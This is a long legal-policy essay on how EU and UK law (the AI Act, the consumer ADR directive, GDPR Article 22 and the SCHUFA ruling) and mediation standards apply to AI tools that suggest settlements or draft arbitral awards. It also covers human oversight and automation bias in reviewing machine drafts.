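| Narrow procedural task | Sorts exhibits into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels exhibits "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Corrects the style of an award that the arbitrator has written | Checks her award and produces a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in decisions | Flags a finished award that departs from earlier ones, for a person to review | Infers criteria from earlier awards and proposes a new result |
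| Preparatory task | Lists legal provisions that are relevant to this type of dispute | Recommends who should win |

Most of the argument will probably be about preparatory tasks, because a provider can describe almost any suggestion as preparation for the human's decision. The Commission says the output of such a task must be general information. A list of statutes on extra work in building contracts would qualify, but a note that the subcontractor should receive 60,000 dollars would not, because a tool that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case "plays a decisive role" in the decision.

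The assumption that people defer to a tool's recommendations is too strong as a description of how they behave. Judges in Virginia often overrode the risk score they were given, and its influence shrank over the years. The assumption makes more sense as a presumption, because providers have to classify a system before they sell it, when nobody can yet measure how far arbitrators will defer to it.

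The exemption for improving finished work could encourage institutions to adopt the better practice of having a person draft the decision before software checks it. One of the Commission's examples is a program that compares a judge's completed draft with the case file and lists factual points the draft doesn't address. The program is exempt if it doesn't assess credibility or suggest how to resolve those points. In the construction dispute, such a program could flag that the arbitrator's draft award of 20,000 dollars ignores a page of the site diary, as long as it didn't suggest what the page proved. A program that wrote the award for her would be high-risk and could also anchor her judgment to its draft.

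A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their behaviour or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions but also evaluates the recruiters who made them. An institution that used AI to look for arbitrators who approve too many drafts could lose the exemption for the same reason. It can avoid this by counting overrides in a spreadsheet instead.

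Some tools fall outside point 8(a), so they don't need an exemption. They include software that finds passages in the evidence and builds a timeline from it, provided it doesn't evaluate the material. Such a timeline could still leave out the diary page. Similarly, the Commission acknowledges that mistakes in a court transcript may affect people's fundamental rights, but says this doesn't by itself make transcription software high-risk.

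The draft is inconsistent about tools that do only half of what point 8(a) describes. Paragraph 425 covers a tool for ADR bodies if it helps to research and interpret the facts and law *and* to apply the law to the facts, but paragraph 434 replaces that *and* with *or*. A program that picks out each side's strongest evidence in a contract dispute but never applies the contract to it would therefore be high-risk under paragraph 434 but outside the rules under paragraph 425.

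The Act itself uses "and". But in paragraph 418 the Commission says that either task is enough for courts, and it explains the ADR rule as a way to ensure the same level of protection outside the courts. The Commission therefore probably means "or", and the final guidelines ought to use that word in both places.

### When an outcome has legal effects

The Commission's list of ADR bodies includes arbitral institutions, mediation centres, labour conciliation services, equality bodies and some professional disciplinary bodies. It doesn't include an arbitrator whom two firms appoint without an institution, but the Commission gives arbitration as an example of ADR, so a tool built for such arbitrators is probably covered too.

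A tool for one of these bodies is high-risk if the outcome of the procedure binds at least one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute. Arbitral awards generally bind the parties, so tools for drafting them are high-risk. Tools for procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation are not high-risk.

This resembles the acceptance test, except that an unsigned draft award doesn't count as a mere suggestion, because the Commission considers the award that the procedure will produce rather than the draft alone.

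The parties to an AI-led arbitration at the American Arbitration Association can agree that their award will be advisory. In the EU, that choice wouldn't change the classification of the software that drafts the award, since it would still be intended for binding awards too. A provider that designed and sold the same software only for advisory awards could argue that the software was not high-risk.

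### Consumer disputes

In consumer disputes, a second law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), also covers non-binding suggestions. Portolano's *ADR in the digital era* explains that the ADR body must tell the parties about any automated means in the decision-making process before the procedure begins, and that the parties can ask for a human review. According to Conventus Law's *The new alternative dispute resolution framework*, a competent person from the ADR body must carry out the review.

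The European Commission describes the decision-making process as including actions that influence whether the body takes up a dispute or how the dispute ends, but not purely administrative or technical tasks. The safeguards also cover technology that isn't AI, so an ombudsman scheme would have to tell consumers if it used even a simple fixed formula to reject complaints with a low predicted chance of success.

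Accounts differ on when the duty to give notice applies. Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, describes it as applying when the automated means are "non-high-risk". On that reading, the directive would not entitle consumers to notice of the software with the most power over them. The Commission describes the safeguards as applying in parallel with the AI Act. This makes more sense, because the high-risk rules mainly concern how the provider builds the system and how the ADR body uses it.

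The directive entered into force on 19 January 2026. Member states must pass the necessary laws by 20 March 2028 and apply them from 20 September 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

A right to review on request also helps only those who ask for it. A consumer who receives a plausible recommendation may not know that the software overlooked her best evidence. If EU consumers accept first recommendations as often as users of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service do, most automated recommendations will never get a human review under the directive.

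### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the individual, if legislation authorises it, or if the individual has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

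The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee issue a result that software produced. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates the probability that people will repay their debts, and a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from it. When she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

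The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's formal decision counted, because the bank generally couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

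The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it, and the pattern the Court relied on doesn't show how many of the same people the banks would have refused without a score. The rule is easier to enforce without that evidence, because an individual could never obtain it, but an accurate score that confirms the bank's own view might then count as a decision.

The judgment concerned credit, and its wording refers to contracts, so applying it to arbitration would extend it. Its reasoning would suggest that a draft award is an automated decision if arbitrators nearly always sign such drafts. The company that generated the draft might then owe an individual an explanation, even if it only supplied the arbitral institution with software and described the output as a suggestion.

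### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to data protection law took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

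The Act also relaxes the old restriction. Organisations can now take significant automated decisions much more freely, although tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the individual about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Whether a human was meaningfully involved therefore now mostly determines whether the individual receives these safeguards, and less often whether the decision is lawful.

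The British test is close to the opportunity test, and the Information Commissioner's criteria of authority, competence and independence help to define it. It focuses on what the person did, whereas the SCHUFA judgment focuses on how much the score mattered. If an arbitrator spends a day on each file and still signs 96 of every 100 drafts unchanged, her involvement looks meaningful under the British test. Under SCHUFA, someone could argue from the 96 per cent that she draws strongly on the drafts, although she may simply agree with them. British courts can take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

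Both tests are difficult for a losing party to use in arbitration. The British test depends on how the arbitrator worked, but deliberations are secret. The SCHUFA test depends on a pattern across many cases, which only the institution can see.

### Three outcomes under four sets of rules

The table applies these rules to three cases in which software has proposed the outcome: a draft award, an ombudsman's decision that binds only the trader, and a mediated settlement that a court later makes enforceable.

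| Rule | Draft award | Ombudsman's decision binding only the trader | Mediated settlement later made enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's draft reads it | High-risk | High-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| EU consumer ADR directive | Notice and review, but only in consumer disputes | Notice and review | Notice and review, but only in consumer disputes |
| Article 22 GDPR | Protects individuals if the arbitrator draws strongly on the draft | May protect the consumer, but not a company | Probably doesn't apply |
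| UK test | Protects individuals if the arbitrator's involvement isn't meaningful | May protect the consumer if the ombudsman's involvement isn't meaningful | Probably doesn't apply |

How data protection law applies to the draft award depends on who the parties are. If the subcontractor in the construction dispute is a company, it has no rights under Article 22 or its British replacement, but a self-employed builder may have them, even with the same software and the same missing diary page. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction for ADR tools, and the Commission expressly includes bodies that resolve disputes between businesses.

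A self-employed builder who opted into an AI-led procedure may also have given explicit consent to an automated decision. He would keep the right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention, but it isn't clear how he could use that right once the arbitrator has signed an award she has no power to reopen.

The software is high-risk because the ombudsman's decision can bind the trader without its agreement. Yet if the trader is a company, it has no protection under Article 22. Data protection law protects the consumer, even though she can reject the decision and go to court. An ombudsman's refusal to award anything might still affect her in a "similarly significant" way, since a free procedure may have been her only realistic chance of compensation.

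Many complaints never reach that stage. Suppose a scheme in the EU has the same two stages as the Financial Ombudsman Service and uses software only for the first, non-binding recommendation. The software is high-risk if the procedure counts as a whole, because the procedure can end in a decision that binds the trader, but not if the recommendation counts as the outcome. The draft guidelines don't settle which interpretation is right. The case for treating the software as high-risk is strongest if the ombudsman also sees the recommendation, because it can then influence the binding decision directly.

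Mediated settlements are the hardest to classify. A program suggests 42,000 dollars, both firms accept, and they ask a court to make their agreement enforceable, as the EU's Mediation Directive allows. The agreement then has the same effect as a judgment. The Commission mentions this possibility but doesn't say whether it makes the program high-risk.

The better view is that a program doesn't become high-risk because a court may later enforce the settlement. The settlement's legal force comes from the parties' agreement and their later request to the court, and either firm could have refused the figure. A provider also has to classify its program before anyone uses it, when it can't know which settlements will end up in court. If the possibility of enforcement were enough, nearly every mediation tool in the EU would be high-risk, and the Commission's exclusion of voluntary agreements would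 have very little effect.

Parties who settle during an arbitration can get a similar result by asking the tribunal to record their terms as an award. A provider that sells a settlement tool to arbitral institutions for this purpose is in a weaker position than one that sells it to mediation centres, because it knows the procedure will end in a binding award. But the award would contain only what the parties had agreed, so there is little reason to treat the tool differently.

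### Suggestions that people can refuse

The Commission's draft leaves out software that binds nobody but may influence many people. The obvious defence is that parties can refuse suggestions they dislike. Evidence from Mexico partly supports this, since workers who had not yet sued gave the calculator's prediction an average weight of only about 0.12.

A small influence can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a drafting tool and a settlement tool each make a 10,000-dollar mistake in a tenth of their cases. The drafting tool handles 100 cases, and arbitrators sign 90 per cent of its wrong drafts, so nine awards are wrong and 90,000 dollars goes to the wrong parties. The settlement tool handles 17,000 cases, about as many as amica has, and the parties move 12 per cent of the way towards its wrong figures. Its mistakes then shift 1,200 dollars in each of 1,700 cases, or about 2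 million dollars in total, in the wrong direction.

The drafting tool does more harm per case, though, with an average loss of 900 dollars compared with 120. Its mistakes also fall on a few people who lose the full 10,000 dollars and can't do anything about it. That is a good reason to put the strictest rules on binding outcomes, but not to assume that the other tools are safe.

A party is also less free to refuse the tool's figure if it faces a heavy costs penalty for doing so. The Commission's draft doesn't discuss such penalties. One could reasonably argue that they are a legal effect of the procedure, which would make the tool high-risk even though nobody has to accept its figure.

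Other parties, such as couples dividing a pension for the first time, could refuse a tool's figures but may not know that they should. The AI Act doesn't require the provider of a non-binding tool to test its figures against decided cases. Classifying all such tools as high-risk would be an expensive remedy. Small mediation services might stop offering them, leaving people who can't afford lawyers with less information than they have now.

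Telling people that a machine produced the figure would take much less work, but the law requires it only in some situations. Legal 500 reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. That rule covers a couple who type into a settlement program themselves, but it doesn't clearly cover a couple whose mediator consults the program and presents its figure as her own. The consumer directive wouldn't help the second couple, because neither spouse is a trader. The AI Act's high-risk rules wouldn't apply to the program, because the couple could refuse the figure.

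## Oversight where the tool only suggests

When parties are free to refuse a tool's figure, the AI Act's high-risk rules usually don't apply, so most of the protection has to come from the mediator and whoever runs the tool. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) require a mediator to protect, among other things, the parties' self-determination and the mediator's own impartiality, including the appearance of it. Self-determination means that each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, but they warn mediators that others might treat them as a standard of care.

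Newer guidance applies these principles to AI. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) are the first instrument devoted to the subject, according to slides shown at UNCITRAL (2026). The guidelines cover systems that generate content but not software that follows fixed rules, such as a blind-bidding program. Yet a claimant who misunderstands that program's midpoint rule can lose as much as one who trusts a chatbot too far. It makes more sense to base the duties on what the parties need in order to choose freely, whatever the technology.

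### Notice and consent

A firm can't make an informed choice about a figure without knowing where it came from. Virginia courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, a guide for mediators dated July 2026, advises them to disclose in advance any technology that may substantively affect the process, including technology they used only to prepare. It also advises them to explain the technology's limits and risks.

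*Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026), which the Singapore Mediation Centre published with Microsoft, contains a disclosure statement that mediators can adapt. It covers what the mediator will use AI for, the chance of errors and bias, and the mediator's promise to assess the output independently. It does not name the tool, so parties who want to know which one it is have to ask.

For a tool that proposes amounts, they also need to know what data its developers used. In the construction dispute, a figure based on past awards estimates what the subcontractor would get in arbitration. A figure based on past settlements also reflects how badly earlier subcontractors needed the cash. The Council of Europe's *Online Dispute Resolution Mechanisms in Civil and Administrative Court Proceedings* (2021), the nearest existing standard, calls for a plain-language explanation of how such systems are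 designed and operate. Those guidelines are not binding and concern courts, though states may extend them to mediation.

In the EU, the AI Act makes part of this notice compulsory by requiring that people be told when they are interacting with AI. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. William Fry, another law firm, puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some older systems have until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate, but that extension doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. A settlement tool could probably satisfy this duty with one line on its opening screen, without informing the parties about its data or accuracy.

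Notice is of little use to a party that can't object. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells British mediators to get their clients' consent to the tools they use, and the Virginia courts ask for the informed consent of all parties. The Virginia guide lets a party who is uncomfortable with the technology opt out of the mediation, which is a poor option for someone who wants to mediate without the technology. The guide also advises mediators not to use technology that makes any party uncomfortable. This rule is better because the mediation can go ahead without the tool.

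### Presenting a prediction of 35,000 to 48,000 dollars

Suppose that both firms in the construction dispute consent, and that the tool predicts 35,000 to 48,000 dollars. Before showing them this range, the tool should privately collect each firm's own estimate of what an arbitrator would award, with reasons, because people with no estimate of their own are the most exposed to anchoring. None of the mediation standards includes this step. One drawback is that people who have written down a number may feel they have to defend it, though they have less reason to if the other side never sees it. A mediation centre that keeps the answers can also calculate how much the tool's predictions influence people.

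The tool must then explain what the range means. An arbitrator would award either 20,000 or 60,000 dollars, so this can't be a range of likely awards. It could be a range for the average award:

20,000 + 0.375 × 40,000 = 35,000 dollars

20,000 + 0.70 × 40,000 = 48,000 dollars.

On that reading, the tool estimates that the subcontractor has a 37.5 to 70 per cent chance of winning. The prediction is obviously rough when expressed as a chance.

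A bad way to present it would be:

> Our AI has analysed your dispute. Fair settlement value: $41,500. Nine out of ten users accept our figure. Accept now?

The 41,500 dollars is only the midpoint of the range, and nothing in the prediction makes it fair. SMC tells mediators not to ask AI what settlement is "fair" at all. Slaw's *AI in Mediation. the Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a practitioner's column in a Canadian legal magazine, rates settlement ranges as a high-risk use of AI and warns against false precision. It recommends asking which assumptions the analysis contains, which facts are uncertain and which interests have no monetary value. A better version would answer some of those questions before anyone asks:

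> This estimate comes from software, and both firms see the same page. An arbitrator would probably award either $20,000 or $60,000, depending on whether the site manager ordered the extra work. The software estimates the subcontractor's chance of proving that he did at 37.5 to 70 per cent. Over many such cases, the average award would be $35,000 to $48,000, before costs. The claimant won 66 of 120 decided disputes with a similar estimate. The estimate is based on the contract, the invoices and the site diary. It doesn't account for the emails or for whether you want to work together again. You can ignore it without penalty, and we won't tell the other firm or any arbitrator what you thought of it.

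The drawback of a range is that each firm may believe the end that suits it, though in this case they could still settle. If the subcontractor expects to win 48,000 dollars and would spend 8,000 on the arbitration, it should accept anything above 40,000. If the contractor expects to pay 35,000 plus its own 8,000 in costs, it should offer up to 43,000. The overlap of 3,000 dollars is their combined costs of 16,000 minus the range's width of 13,000. If the range were wider than 16,000, optimistic readings could prevent a deal that a single figure would have produced. That would be a real loss, but the single figure would have hidden how uncertain the tool's estimate was.

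Both firms should see the same page because a mediator who shows them different figures, or shows a figure to only one of them, no longer looks impartial. The Council of Europe guidelines also oppose any use of online dispute resolution that gives one party an unfair advantage. Tailoring the figures may not lead to more settlements, since in the Mexican experiment they rose about as much with the full printout as with selective ones.

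A party can also bring a prediction from its own tool to the mediation. The American Arbitration Association warns neutrals against relying too heavily on output from one party or one vendor. The mediator could ask that party to share both the result and what it entered into the tool, because a prediction made from the contractor's papers alone may leave out the site diary.

### What the mediator types in

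Mediators often meet each side separately, and the Model Standards bar them from passing on what they hear there "directly or indirectly" without consent. A tool's output can reveal this information indirectly. Suppose the contractor admits in private that it would pay 50,000 dollars to keep this subcontractor for its next site. The mediator enters this into the tool, and the predicted range rises from 35,000–48,000 to 42,000–52,000. If she shows the subcontractor the new range, the subcontractor will guess that the contractor has said something useful.

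SMC advises mediators to keep private-session material out of AI tools unless they have the party's consent and a clear, audited arrangement with the supplier. This limits what the supplier can do with the information, but a figure based on that material could still reveal it to the other side. To prevent that, the mediator should base any figure she shows to both sides only on material that both have seen.

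The supplier is a risk too, since it may keep what people type into a free chatbot and use it for training. SMC would never allow confidential material in such tools but permits it, with care, in software that an organisation licenses under data protection terms. Microsoft sells such licensed software, so it has an interest in this advice, but the distinction is sensible. Removing the parties' names may not be enough, because Slaw points out that people in a small community or a specialised industry can recognise a dispute from its facts. The Virginia guide suggests checking a general chatbot's settings or asking it about its privacy protocols. Asking the chatbot is unreliable, because it can describe its supplier's policy wrongly.

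### The mediator's own figure

The Model Standards prohibit mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact. A mediator who took the $41,500 figure from a program but tells the firms it reflects her thirty years in construction breaks this rule if the figure's source would matter to them, as it usually would. SMC also tells mediators never to present an AI-generated option as their own preferred outcome.

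Slaw recommends using AI-generated proposals only as private preparation. This keeps the parties from treating the tool's number as objective, but it can make the tool's influence harder to see. Suppose a mediator plans to propose $46,000 but, after reading the tool's range, proposes $42,000. The parties will think the figure is hers alone, and she may think so too.

She could reduce this problem by writing down her own figure before she opens the tool. If she then changes her proposal because of the tool, she should tell the parties that she consulted it and show them its range. She shouldn't tell them her original figure, because the subcontractor would treat 46,000 as the new minimum. The mediation centre could keep her original figure confidential and use it to measure how far its mediators follow the tool.

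### When no mediator is present

The Model Standards impose these duties on a person. If a program deals with the parties directly, nobody in the conversation has them, so the operator has to take them on. Operators differ widely, as a classification of dispute resolution platforms reported in UNCITRAL (2026) shows. Some platforms exist only to resolve disputes online, some are complaint systems inside a larger online marketplace, and some only carry documents and messages for conventional arbitration and mediation. Even a platform that exists only to resolve disputes online may appoint human mediators, so whether the operator has to take on the duties depends on whether a mediator takes part in the particular procedure.

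The National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) issued voluntary standards for operators in 2022, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted them in 2025, according to UMass Amherst (2026). ISO's *Transaction assurance in E-commerce* lists accountability, confidentiality, equality, impartiality and transparency among its principles. In 2026 NCTDR and ICODR added guidance on AI, which calls for consistent human oversight and keeps practitioners responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. NCTDR's *Ethical Principles for ODR Initiative* asks operators to disclose the risks and benefits of a process and to make an active effort to ensure that participants can evaluate them.

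Human oversight here must cover the parties' safety and understanding as well as the figures. Under the Model Standards, a mediator who learns of domestic abuse must take appropriate steps, which can include ending the mediation, and should look for ways to help a party who has trouble understanding the options. A program that suggests how to divide a couple's property can't detect that one partner is standing over the other at the keyboard. An operator could at least ask each partner privately whether they feel safe negotiating, offer a call with a trained person at every stage, and have that person read a sample of finished cases each month. That person also needs the authority to switch off the tool.

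Operators can have conflicts of interest that a mediator would not be allowed. An online marketplace earns money from its sellers and may want to keep them happy when a buyer complains. The Council of Europe guidelines say parties should be told about any potential conflict of interest in how a system operates. The Model Standards discourage mediators from accepting a fee that depends on the result, but they don't bind a software company that charges for each settlement. A mediation centre could avoid this conflict by refusing to buy tools priced that way.

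### What is binding

The most detailed binding rules protect EU consumers. Article 9 of the EU's consumer ADR directive (*Access to and requirements applicable to ADR entities and ADR procedures*, 2013) applies when a procedure aims to resolve a dispute by proposing a solution. Before the parties agree to the solution, they must be told that they can refuse it, that they can still go to court, that a court might reach a different result, and what legal effect accepting would have. They must also have reasonable time to reflect. The consumer can withdraw at any stage, and so can the trader unless national law makes its participation compulsory.

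The table separates binding rules from standards and guidance. A dash means that none of the texts discussed above deals specifically with the point.

| Safeguard | Binding rule | Standard or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Telling parties that software is involved | AI Act, if they interact with it directly; EU consumer ADR rules, from 2028 | Virginia courts, SMC |
| Explaining how the tool works | – | Council of Europe, for courts |
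| Getting consent to the tool | – | Virginia courts, Family Mediation Council |
| Showing both sides the same output | – | Follows from the duty of impartiality |
| Giving a range with its uncertainty | – | Slaw warns against false precision |
| Asking for the parties' estimates first | – | – |
| Not passing off a machine's figure | – | Model Standards, SMC |
| Protecting what people type in | Confidentiality and data protection law | All the mediation guidance |
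| Letting parties refuse, with time to reflect | EU consumer ADR rules | Model Standards, on free choice |

The safeguards against anchoring have the least support. Asking for estimates before showing the tool's suggestion is only a proposal, based on psychology rather than on any rule. But it is one of the easiest safeguards to adopt, since it adds only one question to a form.

### Signs that a suggestion has begun to work as a decision

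If nearly everyone accepts a tool's figures, the figures may be good or the parties may have stopped thinking about them. The settlement amounts can help show which. Any settlement between 36,000 and 52,000 dollars could leave both construction firms better off than arbitrating, so firms that bargain should settle at various points in such ranges. If 85 out of 100 pairs settle at exactly the suggested amount, few are bargaining. A program that offers only "accept" and "refuse" buttons can't show whether parties would have bargained, because every settlement will match its figure. Its operator should add a way to make a counter-offer, then ask experienced mediators to value a sample of the cases without seeing the tool's figures. If their valuations differ widely from the settlements, the operator should stop showing a figure until it knows why.

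A penalty for refusing is a clearer sign that a recommendation has become a decision, and an operator can spot it without data. The penalty may be a delay. If a consumer who accepts is paid in two days and one who refuses waits nine months for a human to review the case, the wait may matter more to her than a fee would. The operator should remove the penalty or shorten the queue. If it can't, a person with authority to change the recommended amount should study the case before the consumer has to choose.

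Staff can also put pressure on parties. The Model Standards forbid mediators to undermine the parties' self-determination for the sake of higher settlement rates or because of pressure from provider organisations. A centre that ranks its mediators by how many parties accept the tool's figure creates that pressure and should drop the ranking.

If a party doesn't respond to a tool's suggestion, its silence should count as refusal. The European Parliament and Council's 2025 consumer directive sets a similar default. If a trader doesn't reply in time to an ADR body's invitation to take part in a procedure, normally within 20 working days, the body may presume that the trader has refused and close the case. A tool that treats an unanswered email as consent is making determinations, and its operator should oversee it accordingly.

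The last sign is that the tool's suggested figure reaches the arbitrator. If she sees that the tool suggested 41,500 dollars, a firm that refused that amount must argue against a number that may already have anchored her. The operator can prevent this by keeping the suggestion out of the arbitration file. That won't be enough if the same software later drafts the award, as could happen with the AAA's simulator and its AI Arbitrator. The draft would then repeat the assessment the firm refused, and the arbitrator would only need to sign it. The institution should use a different system for the draft or have the arbitrator decide the main issue before reading the draft.

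## Oversight where the tool drafts or decides

An arbitrator reviewing a machine's draft award can't avoid seeing the figure it proposes, because her job is to check it. For high-risk drafting tools, the EU's AI Act requires the provider and any professional user to make that checking possible, but it doesn't set a share of wrong drafts that the arbitrator has to catch. An institution therefore has to find out for itself how well its reviewers catch wrong drafts and which safeguards help them do better.

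### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that gives its overseers five abilities.

| Ability | For an arbitrator who reviews a draft award |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions | Know, for example, whether the software can read a handwritten site diary |
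| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that she may accept a draft too easily |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "probably" in the analysis reflects a tested probability |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | Write her own award from the exhibits |
| Stop the system | Halt the drafting and carry on without it |

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't oblige the arbitrator to use them. She could have all five and still sign every draft without reading it. She also doesn't need a colleague to confirm the result, because the Act requires separate verification by two people only when a system identifies people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces.

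Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the five. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. It also argues that a duty to make someone aware of the bias is hard to enforce. In arbitration, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the arbitral institution controls other parts of the setting, such as the fee and the deadline.

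The institution's own duties come from Article 26, which applies to "deployers", the people and bodies that use a system professionally. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it seems to present a risk that the Act covers. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". The article doesn't define support, but an arbitrator could reasonably argue that it includes enough paid time to read the exhibits.

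Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would cover an application to set aside an award, which the Model Law requires within three months. It might not be long enough if the losing party waits to object until the winner tries to enforce the award abroad, perhaps years later. An institution that uses AI to draft awards should keep the logs for each award as long as a court could still refuse to enforce it.

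### Institutions, single arbitrators and the right to an explanation

None of these articles mentions arbitrators, so one has to infer their position from the definitions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. An institution that runs a drafting platform fits that description, and the arbitrators on its panel are the people it assigns to oversee the system. If the institution developed the software, it is probably also the provider.

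An arbitrator who buys a drafting tool for her own work is also a deployer, because the amended Act's exemption for individuals covers only "purely personal non-professional activity" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). She would have to monitor the tool, keep any logs under her control and, in effect, assign the oversight to herself. This protects the parties much less than oversight by an institution that can compare her with her colleagues.

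An institution must make sure that the arbitrator oversees the system properly without telling her how to decide. It can do this by checking her work habits rather than her conclusions. In a construction dispute, for example, it could require her to open the site diary before signing the award, but not to accept the diary as accurate.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a deployer must have based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An award normally gives reasons already, so the explanation of the system's role would be the useful part. The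 losing party could learn which issues the software analysed and perhaps whether the arbitrator changed its answer.

The words "taken by the deployer" may defeat this. If the institution is the deployer and the arbitrator makes the award, the deployer hasn't taken the decision, and on a literal reading nobody owes an explanation. An arbitrator who used her own tool would owe one, because she is both deployer and decision-maker. It would be odd to give parties a right against her but not against an institution with better records. A court could avoid this result by holding that the arbitrator also uses the platform under her own authority. The article also allows exceptions in national law, which a country might use to keep deliberations secret.

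A company might struggle to show that losing 40,000 dollars on a building contract affected its fundamental rights, but consumers have a better argument. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the article will probably have limited practical impact beside the similar right in the GDPR. The AlgoSoc view seems more accurate for arbitration, because an explanation that arrives after the award can't reopen it. It could still help a party prove that the arbitrator had delegated her decision.

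It isn't clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the right's starting date, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general start date didn't change. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the main duties for those systems don't begin until December 2027.

### Why a signature is not enough

Suppose that a share *e* of a machine's drafts are wrong, that the reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, and that she spoils a share *f* of the right ones by changing them. After review, the share of wrong awards is

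e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, let e be 8 per cent, c 25 per cent and f 1 per cent. Of 1,000 drafts, 80 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of these and misses 60, then spoils about 9 of the 920 right ones:

0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0692, or 6.9 per cent.

All 1,000 awards now have a human signature, and about 11 fewer are wrong.

| Drafts wrong (e) | Wrong drafts caught (c) | Right drafts spoiled (f) | Awards wrong after review |
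|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 25% | 1% | 6.9% |
| 8% | 80% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 25% | 1% | 2.5% |

In the last row the machine is much better, but the same reviewer raises the error rate from 2 to 2.5 per cent. If an institution improved its software but not its reviewers, review could eventually do more harm than good. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise counts both the risks that human intervention removes and those it introduces.

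The formula assumes that every case has a right answer, which a close case may not have. Parties may also want a person to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and the law of the personal mandate protects that wish. But an institution that presents human review as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes is making a claim about c and should have some evidence for it.

A catch rate as low as 25 per cent is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers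 and from 81 to 25 per cent among moderately experienced ones. Even among very experienced readers, it fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

These figures don't transfer directly, because rating a mammogram is quicker and more visual than deciding a contract dispute. The law students who checked debt cases with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations. The mammogram experiment is still a concern, because an arbitrator on a drafting panel is also likely to see a run of good drafts before a bad one.

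### Deciding before reading the draft

The obvious way to raise c is to have the arbitrator form her own view before she reads the draft. A platform could lock the draft until she has answered the main question, such as whether the site manager ordered the extra work, given two sentences of reasons, and cited the exhibit she relied on.

Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt quick, intuitive judgment and make people think through the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

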